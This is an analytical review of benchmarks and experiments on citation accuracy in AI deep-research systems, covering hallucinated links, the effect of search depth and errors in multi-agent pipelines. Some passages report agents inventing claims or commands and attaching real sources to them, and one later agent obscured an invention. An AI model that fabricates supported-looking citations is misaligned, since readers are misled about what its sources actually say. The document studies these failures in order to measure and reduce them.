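It is easier to check that a link opens than that the page supports a statement. Rao and colleagues checked whether links opened for 53,090 web addresses from DeepResearch Bench reports and 168,021 from answers to ExpertQA, a set of questions that specialists wrote in 32 fields. Their detailed results for DeepResearch Bench cover 23,269 of the addresses, from ten 2025 systems. In these systems, 3% to 13% of the links were hallucinated.

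| System | Links per question | Failed to open | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 113.1 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 41.2 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 24.3 | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 17.4 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 16.1 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o with search | 3.9 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 3.4 | 5.4% | 5.4% |

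Rao and colleagues report that deep research agents hallucinated 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models with an ordinary search tool. But they tested only two such agents, and almost three quarters of the links in the pooled figure came from Gemini's. OpenAI's agent hallucinated 3.5% of its links, which is below the average for ordinary search.

Comparing products within each company gives opposite answers for Google and OpenAI. Google's agent cited several times as many links as its search models and hallucinated almost three times as large a share of them. OpenAI's agent cited at least ten times as many links as any of the four OpenAI search models but hallucinated a smaller share than all of them, whose rates ranged from 5.4% to 8.8%. The samples for those four models are small (296 to 402 links each), so the difference between the agent and the best of them could be chance.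 Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may restrict its links to pages it has visited, though they couldn't check this.

On ExpertQA, three models with search tools provided the links. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 10.7 links per question, and 4.2% of them failed to open. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 28.3, and 9.4% failed. GPT-5.1 gave 46.4, and 8.5% failed. The failure rate therefore rises and then falls slightly as the number of links increases.

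That dip at the end depends on how Rao and colleagues counted Reddit links. About 18% of GPT-5.1's links went to Reddit, which limits automated visits, so the researchers counted them all as working after opening some by hand. Without those links, GPT-5.1's failure rate is 10.4%, and the model with the most links has the highest failure rate. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, though. The links also came from the data that each search tool returned, so they may include pages that the model found but never cited.

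The subject of a question affects how many links fail about as much as the choice of model does. In mathematics, 4.0% of Claude's links failed, compared with 17.4% in healthcare and medicine. A system that gets more medical questions could easily look worse than one that gets more mathematics questions.

### What the archive can't tell

Rao and colleagues call their rates of hallucinated links conservative lower bounds, but gaps in the Wayback Machine push the rates up. Du and colleagues had collected the reports by mid-2025, and Rao and colleagues published in April 2026, so some real pages may have disappeared in between, which could raise the rates further.

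Other errors make the rate too low. An invented address can still open if the website redirects unknown addresses to its home page. But leaving out sites that block automated visitors hides very few dead links. When Rao and colleagues revisited a sample of such pages from ExpertQA with a real browser, 99.7% belonged to working sites. It isn't clear whether the errors in the two directions cancel out.

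The archive's gaps affect comparisons between systems because its coverage is uneven. A research agent that finds obscure pages will cite more pages that nobody saved, so it may appear to invent more links only because it searched more widely. Half of the DeepResearch Bench tasks are in Chinese, and the archive may cover Chinese websites less well. This could account for some of Gemini's 13.3%, but probably not for the whole difference of almost ten points from OpenAI, which answered the same questions.

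Comparing these results with the July accuracy scores suggests that the two products fail in different ways. About 22% of Gemini's statement-source pairs lacked support, and 18.5% of its links didn't open. If the benchmark counts a dead link as a failure, as its formula implies, dead links could explain most of Gemini's errors, and software could catch those without reading any pages. For OpenAI, 25% of pairs lacked support but only 10.1% of links were dead, so most of its errors probably involve pages that open but don't contain the evidence. This comparison is rough, because one link can be cited for several statements and some links may have died after Du and colleagues ran their check.

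### A ranking from one of the competitors

*DRACO* (2026), a newer benchmark that tests newer systems, comes from Perplexity, whose own product ranks first. The team also included a Harvard Business School professor, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Deep Research Race Has a New Leaderboard*. The benchmark's 100 tasks started as requests that people made to Perplexity Deep Research in September and October 2025. An LLM judge grades each report against a checklist that experts wrote for that task. The checklists average about 39 items, about five of which concern citations, mainly whether the report cites suitable primary sources.

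| System | Citation quality | Average output, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research (Claude Opus 4.6) | 64.6% | 8,807 |
| Perplexity Deep Research (Claude Opus 4.5) | 62.5% | 14,314 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with search | 56.2% | 8,143 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 51.5% | 22,066 |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o3) | 45.8% | 24,944 |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 42.5% | 12,615 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 42.1% | 6,174 |

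The results don't include the number of citations, so they don't show directly whether systems that cite more are less accurate. Output length is a poor substitute for that number, and it shows no simple relation to citation scores. The two systems with the longest outputs have middling citation scores, and the system with the shortest output has the lowest.

Perplexity designed this test and its own product scored highest, so the result deserves some suspicion, though parts of the design worked against the company. The team picked requests that had left users dissatisfied. The experts also had to revise the checklist for any task on which Perplexity's product scored above 90%, which happened with about 45% of the tasks. But the tasks reflect what Perplexity's users ask for, and the team rewrote them to resemble requests that succeed on Perplexity.

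The choice of judge changes the scores more than the ranking. Perplexity's best overall score is 70.5% when Google's Gemini 3 Pro is the judge and 50.4% when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 is the judge. The top four systems rank in the same order with both judges and with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5. Lower down, OpenAI's o3 product and Claude Opus 4.5 swap places depending on the judge.

*DRACO* is most useful for its comparisons of systems that share a model. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42.1% for citation quality with a basic search tool and 62.5% inside Perplexity's product. Opus 4.6 gained about eight points from the same change. The software around a model can therefore affect citation quality more than moving to the model's next version.

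Citing very little can make citation quality much worse. *DREAM* (2026) tested Smolagents Open Deep Research, an open-source system, with Opus 4.6 on the English half of DeepResearch Bench. It scored 4.78 on a citation measure, and Tongyi Deep Research, another open-source system, scored 1.03. Both did badly because they rarely attached a source to a claim.

### Comparing products

A name like "Perplexity" or "OpenAI Deep Research" has referred to several systems over time. Scores also depend on the test. Perplexity's deep research product had a citation accuracy of 83% to 90% in DeepResearch Bench, above the 40% to 80% range that Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found across the systems they audited.

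Even which company's product ranks higher can change with the version tested. In *DRACO*, Perplexity's product scores higher than OpenAI's o3 product for breadth and depth of analysis. *DRBench Pro* (2026) finds that o3 Deep Research covers more than Perplexity Sonar Deep Research, which uses a different model from the Perplexity product in *DRACO*. The two papers also use different measures, so their results don't conflict.

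In May 2026, Du and colleagues replaced the judge for DeepResearch Bench after Google announced that it would retire Gemini 2.5 Pro. They put results from the old and new judges on separate leaderboards, so a 2026 system's score under the new judge shouldn't be compared with the 2025 figures above. Those figures are also weak evidence of how accurately the strongest current models cite.

Comparisons between products can still help someone choose between two that were given the same test in the same month. They also show that heavy citation doesn't force accuracy down to Doubao's level of about 53%, since Gemini's product had more than a hundred supported pairs per report in 2025 with an accuracy of around 80%.

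Comparisons between these products can't show how citing more or less would change the accuracy of any one of them. Perplexity and Gemini, for example, also differ in their models, search indexes, rules for attaching links, report lengths and the difficulty of the statements in their reports. Any of these differences could lower accuracy regardless of the number of citations. Separating their effects requires an experiment that keeps the model, questions and search tool the same and changes only how much the system searches or cites.

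## Does searching more make a system's citations less accurate?

Two models cited less accurately when researchers let them search more, but part of the drop may come from how the researchers paired sentences with links. In a separate experiment, a model that read more of each source cited more accurately. So the answer depends on whether a system runs more searches, cites more sources, or reads more of each source.

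Search length, the number of relevant papers retrieved and the number of papers cited often rise together, but they don't have to. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) examined Asta, a research assistant that searches academic papers. Longer searches generally produced reports with more citations, but the number of relevant papers Asta retrieved didn't predict how many it cited. For half of the questions, the report cited more papers than the search had retrieved as relevant.

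The number of searches can also grow faster than the number of pages read. *FS-Researcher* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested one GPT-5 system on ten DeepResearch Bench tasks, giving it 3, 5 or 10 rounds to collect material. Between 3 and 10 rounds, searches per task rose from 29 to 66, but pages read rose only from 32 to 58. The reports cited 37 sources instead of 19, and their quality score rose from 51.2 to 53.1. The paper doesn't give citation accuracy for each number of rounds, so it doesn't show whether the extra searching made citations less accurate.

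*MMLongCite* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of citing more. It gave two Qwen models fixed material and let them cite at most 1, 3, 5 or 10 items per sentence. The combined score for citation precision and recall changed only modestly. This is only mild evidence against a large loss of accuracy, because a combined score can hide a drop in precision behind a gain in recall, and the models didn't have to cite more when the limit rose.

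### From 2 tool calls to 150

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested more searching directly. They first compared 14 models on 130 questions from DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp, a collection of questions whose short answers are hard to find. Each model searched the web and wrote a report with links. A program split the reports into sentences and paired them with links, and each pair then went through three checks:

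- whether the link opens
- whether the page is on the same topic as the sentence, according to an LLM judge
- whether the page supports the facts in the sentence, also according to an LLM judge

A sentence fails the last check if the page contradicts its facts, omits them or leaves them uncertain.

| Model | Link works | Page relevant | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
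| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
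| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the page supported the fact in only 39% to 77% of the pairs of a fact and a cited page. So a working link to a relevant page is weak evidence that the page supports the sentence. The three open models (Pixtral Large, Llama 4 Maverick and OSS-120B) often failed at an earlier stage, producing a report with valid citations for only 17% to 40% of the questions.

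Onweller and colleagues also argue that companies whose models cite more get less accurate citations. They report the total number of cited passages for only one model, GPT-5 Mini, which had 1,272 and the lowest accuracy of the 11 models. The companies' accuracy ranges overlap too, since GPT-5.2 was more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.5. This comparison between products has the same weaknesses as the earlier ones.

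The depth test is more informative because it keeps the model the same. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote reports under seven limits on tool calls, which are requests to an outside tool such as a search engine.

| Limit on tool calls | GPT-5.4: relevant | GPT-5.4: supported | Opus 4.6: relevant | Opus 4.6: supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100.0% | 78.6% | 100.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 45.9% | 92.3% | 74.4% |
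| 30 | 97.8% | 43.0% | 100.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 96.5% | 38.0% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 99.1% | 35.5% | 97.9% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 95.3% | 37.2% | 100.0% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 99.2% | 16.7% | 100.0% | 57.9% |

Citation accuracy fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Opus 4.6, which were losses of 79% and 28% relative to their starting accuracy. The paper's abstract gives the average fall as about 42%, meaning percentage points. Relevance stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues conclude that the models still choose suitable pages but are overloaded with information when they write.

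Accuracy fell unevenly as the call limit rose. More than half of GPT-5.4's drop came between 2 and 10 calls. Its accuracy then fell by 9 points between 10 and 100 calls, and by another 20 between 100 and 150. Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 22 points in total, about 19 of them by 50 calls. For both models, raising the limit from 50 to 100 made little difference.

### Could the counting exaggerate the fall?

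The depth results don't include the number of pairs or a margin of error, and the percentages are consistent with quite small samples. Opus 4.6's figures at 50 calls match 49 pairs, 30 of them supported, and GPT-5.4's at 150 calls match 120 pairs, 20 of them supported. GPT-5.4's 78.6% at two calls could be 11 pairs out of 14. These are the smallest likely numbers, and larger samples would also fit. In the main comparison, each model may have answered only 30 questions, not 130. The share of questions for which each model produced valid citations is always a multiple of one thirtieth, such as 83.3% or 96.7%, and 130 questions can't produce those percentages.

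With samples this small, Opus 4.6's fall from 74.4% at 10 calls to 57.9% at 150 could be chance. GPT-5.4's overall fall is too large to be chance if the pairs are independent, but pairs from the same report usually aren't. The order of the results is better evidence. If the limit made no difference, seven figures would come this close to a steady decline only about one time in 700, and both models' figures did. The measured scores therefore probably fell, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

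A system's score can fall without its citations getting worse, because of how the program pairs sentences with links. When a link comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to all the preceding sentences that have no link. Suppose a paragraph on Port Arden has four sentences, about injuries, costs, ridership and local shops, followed by four links that each support a different sentence. The program pairs every sentence with every link, and only 4 of the 16 pairs are supported, so citation accuracy is 25%. If the same links each came straight after the sentence they support, there would be 4 pairs and accuracy would be 100%.

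If a system that searches longer also writes longer paragraphs with more links at the end, its score will fall even if it makes no more mistakes. Relevance will stay high, because all four pages are about bike lanes in Port Arden. Onweller and colleagues take this combination of a lower score and high relevance as a sign of overload. The effect can also be large in a small sample, since a paragraph with six sentences and six links at the end produces 36 pairs, 30 of them unsupported.

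Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's models write this way. On DeepResearch Bench, Zhu and colleagues' system had a citation accuracy of 60.0% with GPT-5, 76.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 78.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and colleagues think GPT-5 scored lower because it tends to put several citations together at the end of a paragraph. If GPT-5.4 does the same, this could help explain why its score fell so much further than Opus 4.6's. This is a guess, because Onweller and colleagues don't report where the links were at each limit.

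The pairing rule can also count a missing citation as a wrong one. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) describes models that often begin citing only after one or two sentences with no source. The missing sources are a fault, but the link that follows may still support the sentence it was meant for.

How much of each page the judge reads may also distort the results. For the relevance check, it gets only the first 5,000 characters, or about 800 words. Onweller and colleagues don't say whether the fact check uses the same shortened text. If it does, any fact from further down the page counts as unsupported. A system limited to two calls will probably rely on search extracts and the tops of pages, while one with 150 calls has more chances to take a figure from the middle of a long PDF. That citation would still pass the relevance check, because the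 opening of a document usually shows its topic. This explanation doesn't hold if the fact check uses the whole page.

Opus 4.6's pages were relevant less often in the main comparison (83.9%) than at any limit in the depth test (at least 92.3%), so the two tests probably used different questions or very few questions.

The test is therefore reasonable evidence that these two models score worse when they search more, but weak evidence of how many of their citations a careful reader would reject. A higher limit also changes several things, including the number of sources, the length of the report and the kind of statements in it, so even if the whole decline is real, the test can't show which of these changes causes it.

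### Reading more of each source

Chaganti kept the searching fixed and varied how much of each source the model could read. The model, Qwen3-4B, has about 4 billion parameters and is small enough to run on a laptop. It wrote a cited report for each of the 63 questions based on recent papers, seeing the first 400, 800, 1,200 or 1,500 characters of each source. In one version, it used the papers its own search had found. In the other, Chaganti gave it the papers on the reference list, so that poor search results couldn't limit its reports.

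| Characters per source | Supported, own search | Source coverage, own search | Supported, listed papers | Source coverage, listed papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 800 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| 1,200 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| 1,500 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

With its own search results, the model's share of supported statements rose from 0.45 to 0.58. The average number of cited statements also rose slightly, from 19 to 21, so the improvement didn't come from writing less. A second automatic judge found a similar rise, from 0.44 to 0.61, though the two judges agreed on only 75% of individual statements.

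Reading more didn't help the model find more sources. The search returned only 43% of the listed papers, and the model already cited more than 90% of those. Trustworthy coverage, which is the supported share multiplied by source coverage, rose from 0.18 to 0.22 because the supported share increased. Chaganti treats trustworthy coverage as nearly flat, although the rise is statistically significant. With this search engine, the score couldn't exceed 0.43 even if the model cited every listed paper it found and made no mistakes.

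Comparing the two versions is the closest thing here to a direct test of the trade-off. When the model could read only 400 characters of each paper, giving it better papers raised its source coverage from 0.40 to 0.63 but lowered its support from 0.45 to 0.37. At 1,500 characters, the better papers still gave much higher coverage, and support was the same in both versions. This pattern is less clear-cut because the second judge's scores showed only a two-point gap at 400 characters.

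This result may not apply to larger systems. All the amounts of text tested were small, since 1,500 characters is about the length of a paper's abstract. The model may also have improved because the extra text let it finish reading the abstract. About 400 of the 1,062 documents in the library had no full text. Chaganti also cites an earlier study of Chinese web search, *WebCiteS*, which found that replacing selected extracts with full pages made citations worse. More text may help up to a point and then start to hurt, but no experiment here covers the whole range.

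The more a system reads of each source, the fewer sources it can cite, because all the text must fit in the model's context window. Qwen3-4B could handle 8,192 tokens, including 2,000 for the report. At roughly four characters per token, this leaves room for about 60 sources at 400 characters each but only about 16 at 1,500. A system that keeps adding sources must eventually read less of each one, use a model with a larger context window, or divide the work among several agents.

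### Repairing the report afterward

Chaganti also tested whether a system could write freely and fix its citations later. A separate model checked short reports for weak statements, and the system then either deleted those statements, rewrote them, or attached different sources to them.

| Version | Supported | Source coverage | Trustworthy coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original draft | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.168 |
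| Delete weak statements | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.184 |
| Rewrite weak statements | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.197 |
| Attach other sources | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.185 |

Each repair raised support by more than 20 points and lowered source coverage by about 9 to 12 points. Deleting a statement can remove the only mention of a relevant paper, and the system doesn't search for another. Even attaching other sources reduced coverage, which suggests that the model often chose papers it was already citing.

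Chaganti writes that no repair beat the original draft on trustworthy coverage, but the paper's table shows that all three did, by 0.016 to 0.029. The paper reports no significance test for these differences, so the repairs may have helped slightly or not at all. They did not recover the relevant papers the search missed.

### Where the errors enter

Neither experiment shows where in a system a citation goes wrong. Hirsch and colleagues investigated this in AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, using 20 DeepResearch Bench tasks. They compared each agent's sentences with the material that agent had received, not with the original web pages. An error therefore counts against the agent that introduced it, but not against agents that faithfully repeat it.

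They then traced the faulty sentences in the final reports backward, starting with the last agent. If that agent had introduced an error, they attributed the fault to it. If not, they checked the agent that had supplied the material, and continued until they found an error or reached a web page.

| System | Agent | Sentences with an error | Share of final-report errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Searcher, extracts from one page | 3.8% | 0% |
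| AI-Q | Searcher, answer from several pages | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| AI-Q | Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| MS-Agent | Searcher, summary of one page | 0.9% | 0% |
| MS-Agent | Researcher | 46.6% | 0% |
| MS-Agent | Reporter | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| TrajectoryKit | Searcher, summary of one page | 14.9% | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | 50.0% | 0% |
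| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | 92.5% | 100% |

(MS-Agent has an extra agent, the reporter, which drafts the report before the orchestrator edits it.)

Most errors in the final reports came from the agents that write them, even though AI-Q's researcher made mistakes more than twice as often as its orchestrator. This is partly because the orchestrator doesn't use everything in the notes. The method also stops at the first error it finds, so if the orchestrator drops a link from a sentence that the researcher had already got wrong, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator. The 84.7% figure therefore probably understates how many errors start earlier.

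Some errors do reach the final report. In one AI-Q run, the search service wrote that a new US Space Force office would share tracking data with civilian users, a claim that appeared in none of the pages it had retrieved. The researcher repeated the claim and added links to real articles about the office, and the orchestrator included a shorter version in the report with the same links. In another run, the researcher invented commands for scheduling Google's cloud software and cited the official manual. The orchestrator replaced the commands with a vague statement about scheduling, which made the invention harder to spot.

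The type of error differed between systems. About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations, meaning that the agent's material didn't support the sentence. Most of the rest were missing or incomplete citations. Hallucinations made up about 11% of MS-Agent's errors and 95% of TrajectoryKit's. TrajectoryKit uses a small model for every agent, so Hirsch and colleagues suspect that the model's ability matters more than the arrangement of agents, but they didn't test this by changing the model. Their automatic labels matched human ones for only 76% of 50 sentences.

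Two small changes to AI-Q improved its citations in a follow-up test on 50 tasks. One replaced the researcher's notes with the original page extracts, which had far fewer errors. The other told the orchestrator not to use uncited information. Both raised citation recall from about 64.5% to 70%. The extracts raised citation precision from 87.6% to 94.1%, and the instruction raised it to 91.0%. Report quality barely changed.

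The gains in recall could be due to chance, because they are small compared with the standard errors of 3 to 4 points for each figure. The gain in precision from the extracts is more convincing. The instruction also seems to have reduced one type of error as intended, since sentences with no citation fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors. But its citation errors of all types fell only from 70% to 60% of the total, so incomplete citations and reliance on unsourced notes made up a larger share than before.

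### What could cause a real decline?

If longer searches do make citations worse, there are at least four possible reasons, and the evidence for them varies.

Onweller and colleagues favor diluted attention, the idea that a model uses each passage less well when it has more text to handle. Other long tasks show something similar. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, describes web agents whose success rate fell from 40–50% to below 10% when the same task came after a long history of other activity. In *FlyAOC* (2026), agents collected facts about fruit fly genes from research papers. The share of known facts that a GPT-5-mini system found was 8 to 9 percentage points lower when it could use 32 papers per gene instead of 16.

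Neither result is about citations, though. The web agents mostly lost track of their goal or got stuck in loops, and the *FlyAOC* result could also come from irrelevant papers or failed tool calls. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) notes that most research on this problem gives a model one long text in a single turn, whereas a search builds up material over many steps. Dilution also fits the depth test poorly, because GPT-5.4 lost the most accuracy between 2 and 10 calls, when it probably still had little text to process.

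Long searches don't affect all systems alike either. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, had GPT-5 label the errors in 100 runs of each of two research systems. One system, running on GPT-5, drifted from the original request in 51 runs and wrote unsupported material in 25. The other, running on Step-3.5-Flash, drifted in only 7 but wrote unsupported material in 80, often to fill a required part of the report when it lacked evidence. More searching might help the second system if it found the missing evidence.

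Lost links are a better-documented problem. Hirsch and colleagues saw agents drop them when rewriting notes, and agents can also lose them when revising reports. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked research agents to change only the format of their own reports, for example by adding bullet points. They measured citations for four agents on three sets of questions, and the share of supported statements fell in 11 of the 12 cases. It fell by 9 to 20 points for OpenAI's o4-mini agent and by 30 to 36 points for Perplexity's Sonar, while any drop for the other two was under 6 points. When Chen and colleagues asked Sonar to reflect on its report and revise it, 68% of the new versions had no citations.

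A system that searches longer has more links to track and often goes through more rounds of rewriting, so it should lose more links. No study here has measured this directly. Lost links could still contribute to the decline in the depth test, because a sentence that loses its own link gets paired with the next link in the passage.

Another possibility is that systems make mistakes when they merge facts from several pages. The agents that handled one page at a time made errors in 1% to 15% of cases, while AI-Q's search answers, which combine up to three pages, had errors in 62% of their sentences. Different models wrote these texts, so the number of pages may not explain the whole gap. But precision also improved when AI-Q's orchestrator, using the same model, received separate extracts instead of merged notes. Merging could also explain GPT-5.4's early drop, since there is little to combine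 with two calls, and with ten there may already be several accounts of the same event. Of the four explanations, this one has the most direct support.

Finally, a longer search may lead a system to make statements that are harder to support. After two searches, a report might say only that Port Arden has protected bike lanes, which is easy to support. After fifty, it might compare injury rates on two streets before and after construction, and its source would have to match the streets, the years and the type of injury. Chaganti gives this as the reason for the low support at 400 characters when the model had to use the listed papers. In that case, a lower score may come with a more useful report.

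An experiment could separate the effect of harder statements from the other causes by asking a system to find sources for the same set of statements after 2, 10 and 150 tool calls. If accuracy still fell, harder statements couldn't be the reason. If it stayed level or rose, much of the decline in the depth test would come from harder statements in the longer reports.

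## How much relevant evidence do the reports leave out?

Checking a report's citations doesn't show what evidence the report leaves out. In tests that compare AI-written research reports with experts' work on the same question, the best systems have included about 40% of the experts' facts and roughly a fifth to a quarter of their sources. They do much better on questions with a definite list of answers, where the newest models score above 90%.

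Nobody has a complete list of the sources that bear on an open question, so none of these figures measures the share of all relevant evidence. For whether protected bike lanes make cycling safer, a complete list might include trials in dozens of cities, hospital records, and road safety studies that never mention bike lanes in their titles. Each benchmark instead uses an incomplete substitute, such as a set of known answers, the references in a published paper, or the facts in an expert's report.

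### Questions with a known list of answers

*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) contains 900 questions, many of which have a list as their answer. One requires a list of every country with 1 to 2 million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data from 2023. The system has to decide when to stop searching, which is hard because failing to find another country doesn't prove that there isn't one.

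An LLM judge compares the system's list with the correct one. The table shows some of the results from January 2026. Three of the columns come from the paper, and the column for incomplete lists is the remainder.

| System | Complete, no errors | Incomplete | Complete, with wrong extras | Nothing correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 66.1% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 65.2% | 12.6% | 8.1% | 14.1% |
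| GPT-5 | 59.4% | 14.1% | 6.6% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56.6% | 20.8% | 9.9% | 12.8% |
| o3 Deep Research | 44.2% | 23.9% | 11.7% | 20.1% |

All five systems left out correct answers more often than they added wrong ones to a complete list. Gemini Deep Research had the highest F1 score, 81.9%, so its typical list was mostly right, even though a third of its lists had some fault.

Scores have risen a lot since then. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, lists 94.2% for that generation of Anthropic's models and 94.4% for the earlier Mythos Preview. If those are F1 scores, the comparable January figure is 81.9%, not 66.1%.

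OpenRouter's *DeepSearchQA* (2026) shows how much of this depends on searching. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models, ran the same questions with different limits on search turns. These results all use one search provider, Parallel:

| Model | 1 turn | 5 turns | 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 34.8% | 58.0% | 77.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.7% | 59.4% | 73.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 22.0% | 51.5% | 64.0% |
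| GPT-5.6 Luna | 27.5% | 49.5% | 63.0% |

Each score is the share of lists that were complete and had no wrong items, so a model couldn't raise its score by guessing more. Every model's score rose by at least 30 points between 1 and 25 turns. The scores are lower than those of full research agents partly because the models could read only search extracts, not whole pages.

One of OpenRouter's logs shows how a list ends up incomplete. A model was asked which universities appeared in three different QS rankings for 2021. The correct answer has five universities, but the model named only Harvard and Yale. It had never run a separate search for one of the rankings, the top ten in the United States.

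Breadth is easier to measure in DeepSearchQA than in most research. Many of its questions name the data source to use, so the user has already decided which evidence matters. A single official table may also contain many of the answers, so a complete list doesn't require a wide range of sources.

### Working backward from a known answer

In *Characterizing Deep Research*, Java, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) built LiveDRBench, a benchmark of 100 tasks that don't specify where the system should look. For many of them, the researchers took facts already extracted from a document and made the system work back to the source. For example, a scientific paper might report that a material has a direct band gap of 3.37 eV and an exciton binding energy of 60 meV. The system is given those properties and has to find the material and the paper. If several materials fit, the researchers add more properties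 or accept the extra answers.

Other tasks require a list, such as one of animated films that meet certain conditions on rating and length. Each task involves checking roughly 80 to 140 candidates to find the 8 to 30 that qualify.

The scoring covers both the claim and its supporting details:

score for a claim = (1 if the claim is right, 0 if not) × share of its supporting details that are right

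A claim that names the right material but the wrong paper therefore scores zero. Precision is the total score divided by the number of claims the system made, and recall is the total score divided by the number of claims in the reference answer.

Java and colleagues (2026) added an analysis of the searches when they presented the work at ICLR 2026. For each task, they defined the necessary queries as the smallest set of searches that would find the required information. They also counted independent queries, which explore separate directions, and dependent queries, which build on earlier results.

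| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Necessary queries covered | Independent queries | Dependent queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 66.0% | 64 | 34 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 52.0% | 25 | 15 |
| Gemini Deep Research (2.5 Pro) | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 46.8% | 24 | 39 |

The best F1 score was 0.55, and the systems covered only about half to two thirds of the necessary queries. On the list tasks, OpenAI's precision was 0.81 and its recall was 0.53, so most of the items it listed were correct, but it missed almost half of those it should have listed.

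Java and colleagues conclude that the breadth of search is the main bottleneck, because systems that explored more directions had higher F1 scores. That fits OpenAI's lead, but the comparison covers very few systems. Choosing the right searches seems to matter more than running many of them. Perplexity and Gemini ran almost the same number of independent queries but had quite different scores. DeepResearcher, an open-source system, covered 53.4% of the necessary queries with only about ten searches, while Gemini covered less with more than sixty.

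The number of pages visited is an even weaker guide. On 19 tasks about finding datasets, Perplexity visited more than 40 sources on average and had an F1 score of 0.41. OpenAI visited about half as many and scored 0.55.

The reference answers are also incomplete, although Java and colleagues took unusual care over them. They checked by hand every claim made by the systems they tested and added the correct ones to the reference answer, so that a system isn't penalized for finding something the researchers had missed. But if the researchers and all the systems missed the same film, it isn't in the reference answer and no system loses points for omitting it. Measured recall may therefore be higher than true recall.

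### Can wider searching find more and still cite worse?

These results are compatible with the search-depth experiment, in which two models' citations became less accurate as they made more tool calls. Completeness and citation support are different properties, so one can rise while the other falls.

Suppose twelve cities have published injury figures for protected bike lanes. After two searches, an assistant names two of them and links each to the right page. After fifty searches, it names ten, but four of the links go to the wrong city's page. The share of cities found has risen from 17% to 83%, while citation accuracy has fallen from 100% to 60%. Scoring the answers with DeepSearchQA would show only the first change, and checking the links would show only the second.

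On LiveDRBench's materials tasks, OpenAI's system often named the right paper or the right material, but not both. It scored 0.74 for the paper and 0.50 for the material, but only 0.31 for getting both right.

OpenRouter's test varied the search limit and kept the model the same, so it is stronger evidence than LiveDRBench that searching more makes answers more complete. The search-depth experiment did this too, but its models and questions were different from OpenRouter's. Neither experiment measured both completeness and citation support, so we don't know how much citation accuracy a system loses for each extra relevant fact it finds.

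### Comparing references with an expert's

When a question has no list of answers, researchers often use the references in a published paper instead. In *DeepScholar-Bench*, Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave each system the abstracts of 63 recent papers and asked it to write the related-work section for each. The original sections cite 23 sources on average.

A human expert's reference list is only one reasonable choice, so Patel and colleagues don't expect a system to reproduce all of it. An LLM judge first labels each reference as important, or as unimportant if the writer could have dropped or replaced it. Their metric, reference coverage, is source coverage computed for the important references only.

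They also measure how well known the cited papers are:

document importance = median citation count of the system's sources ÷ median citation count of the expert's sources (with a maximum of 1)

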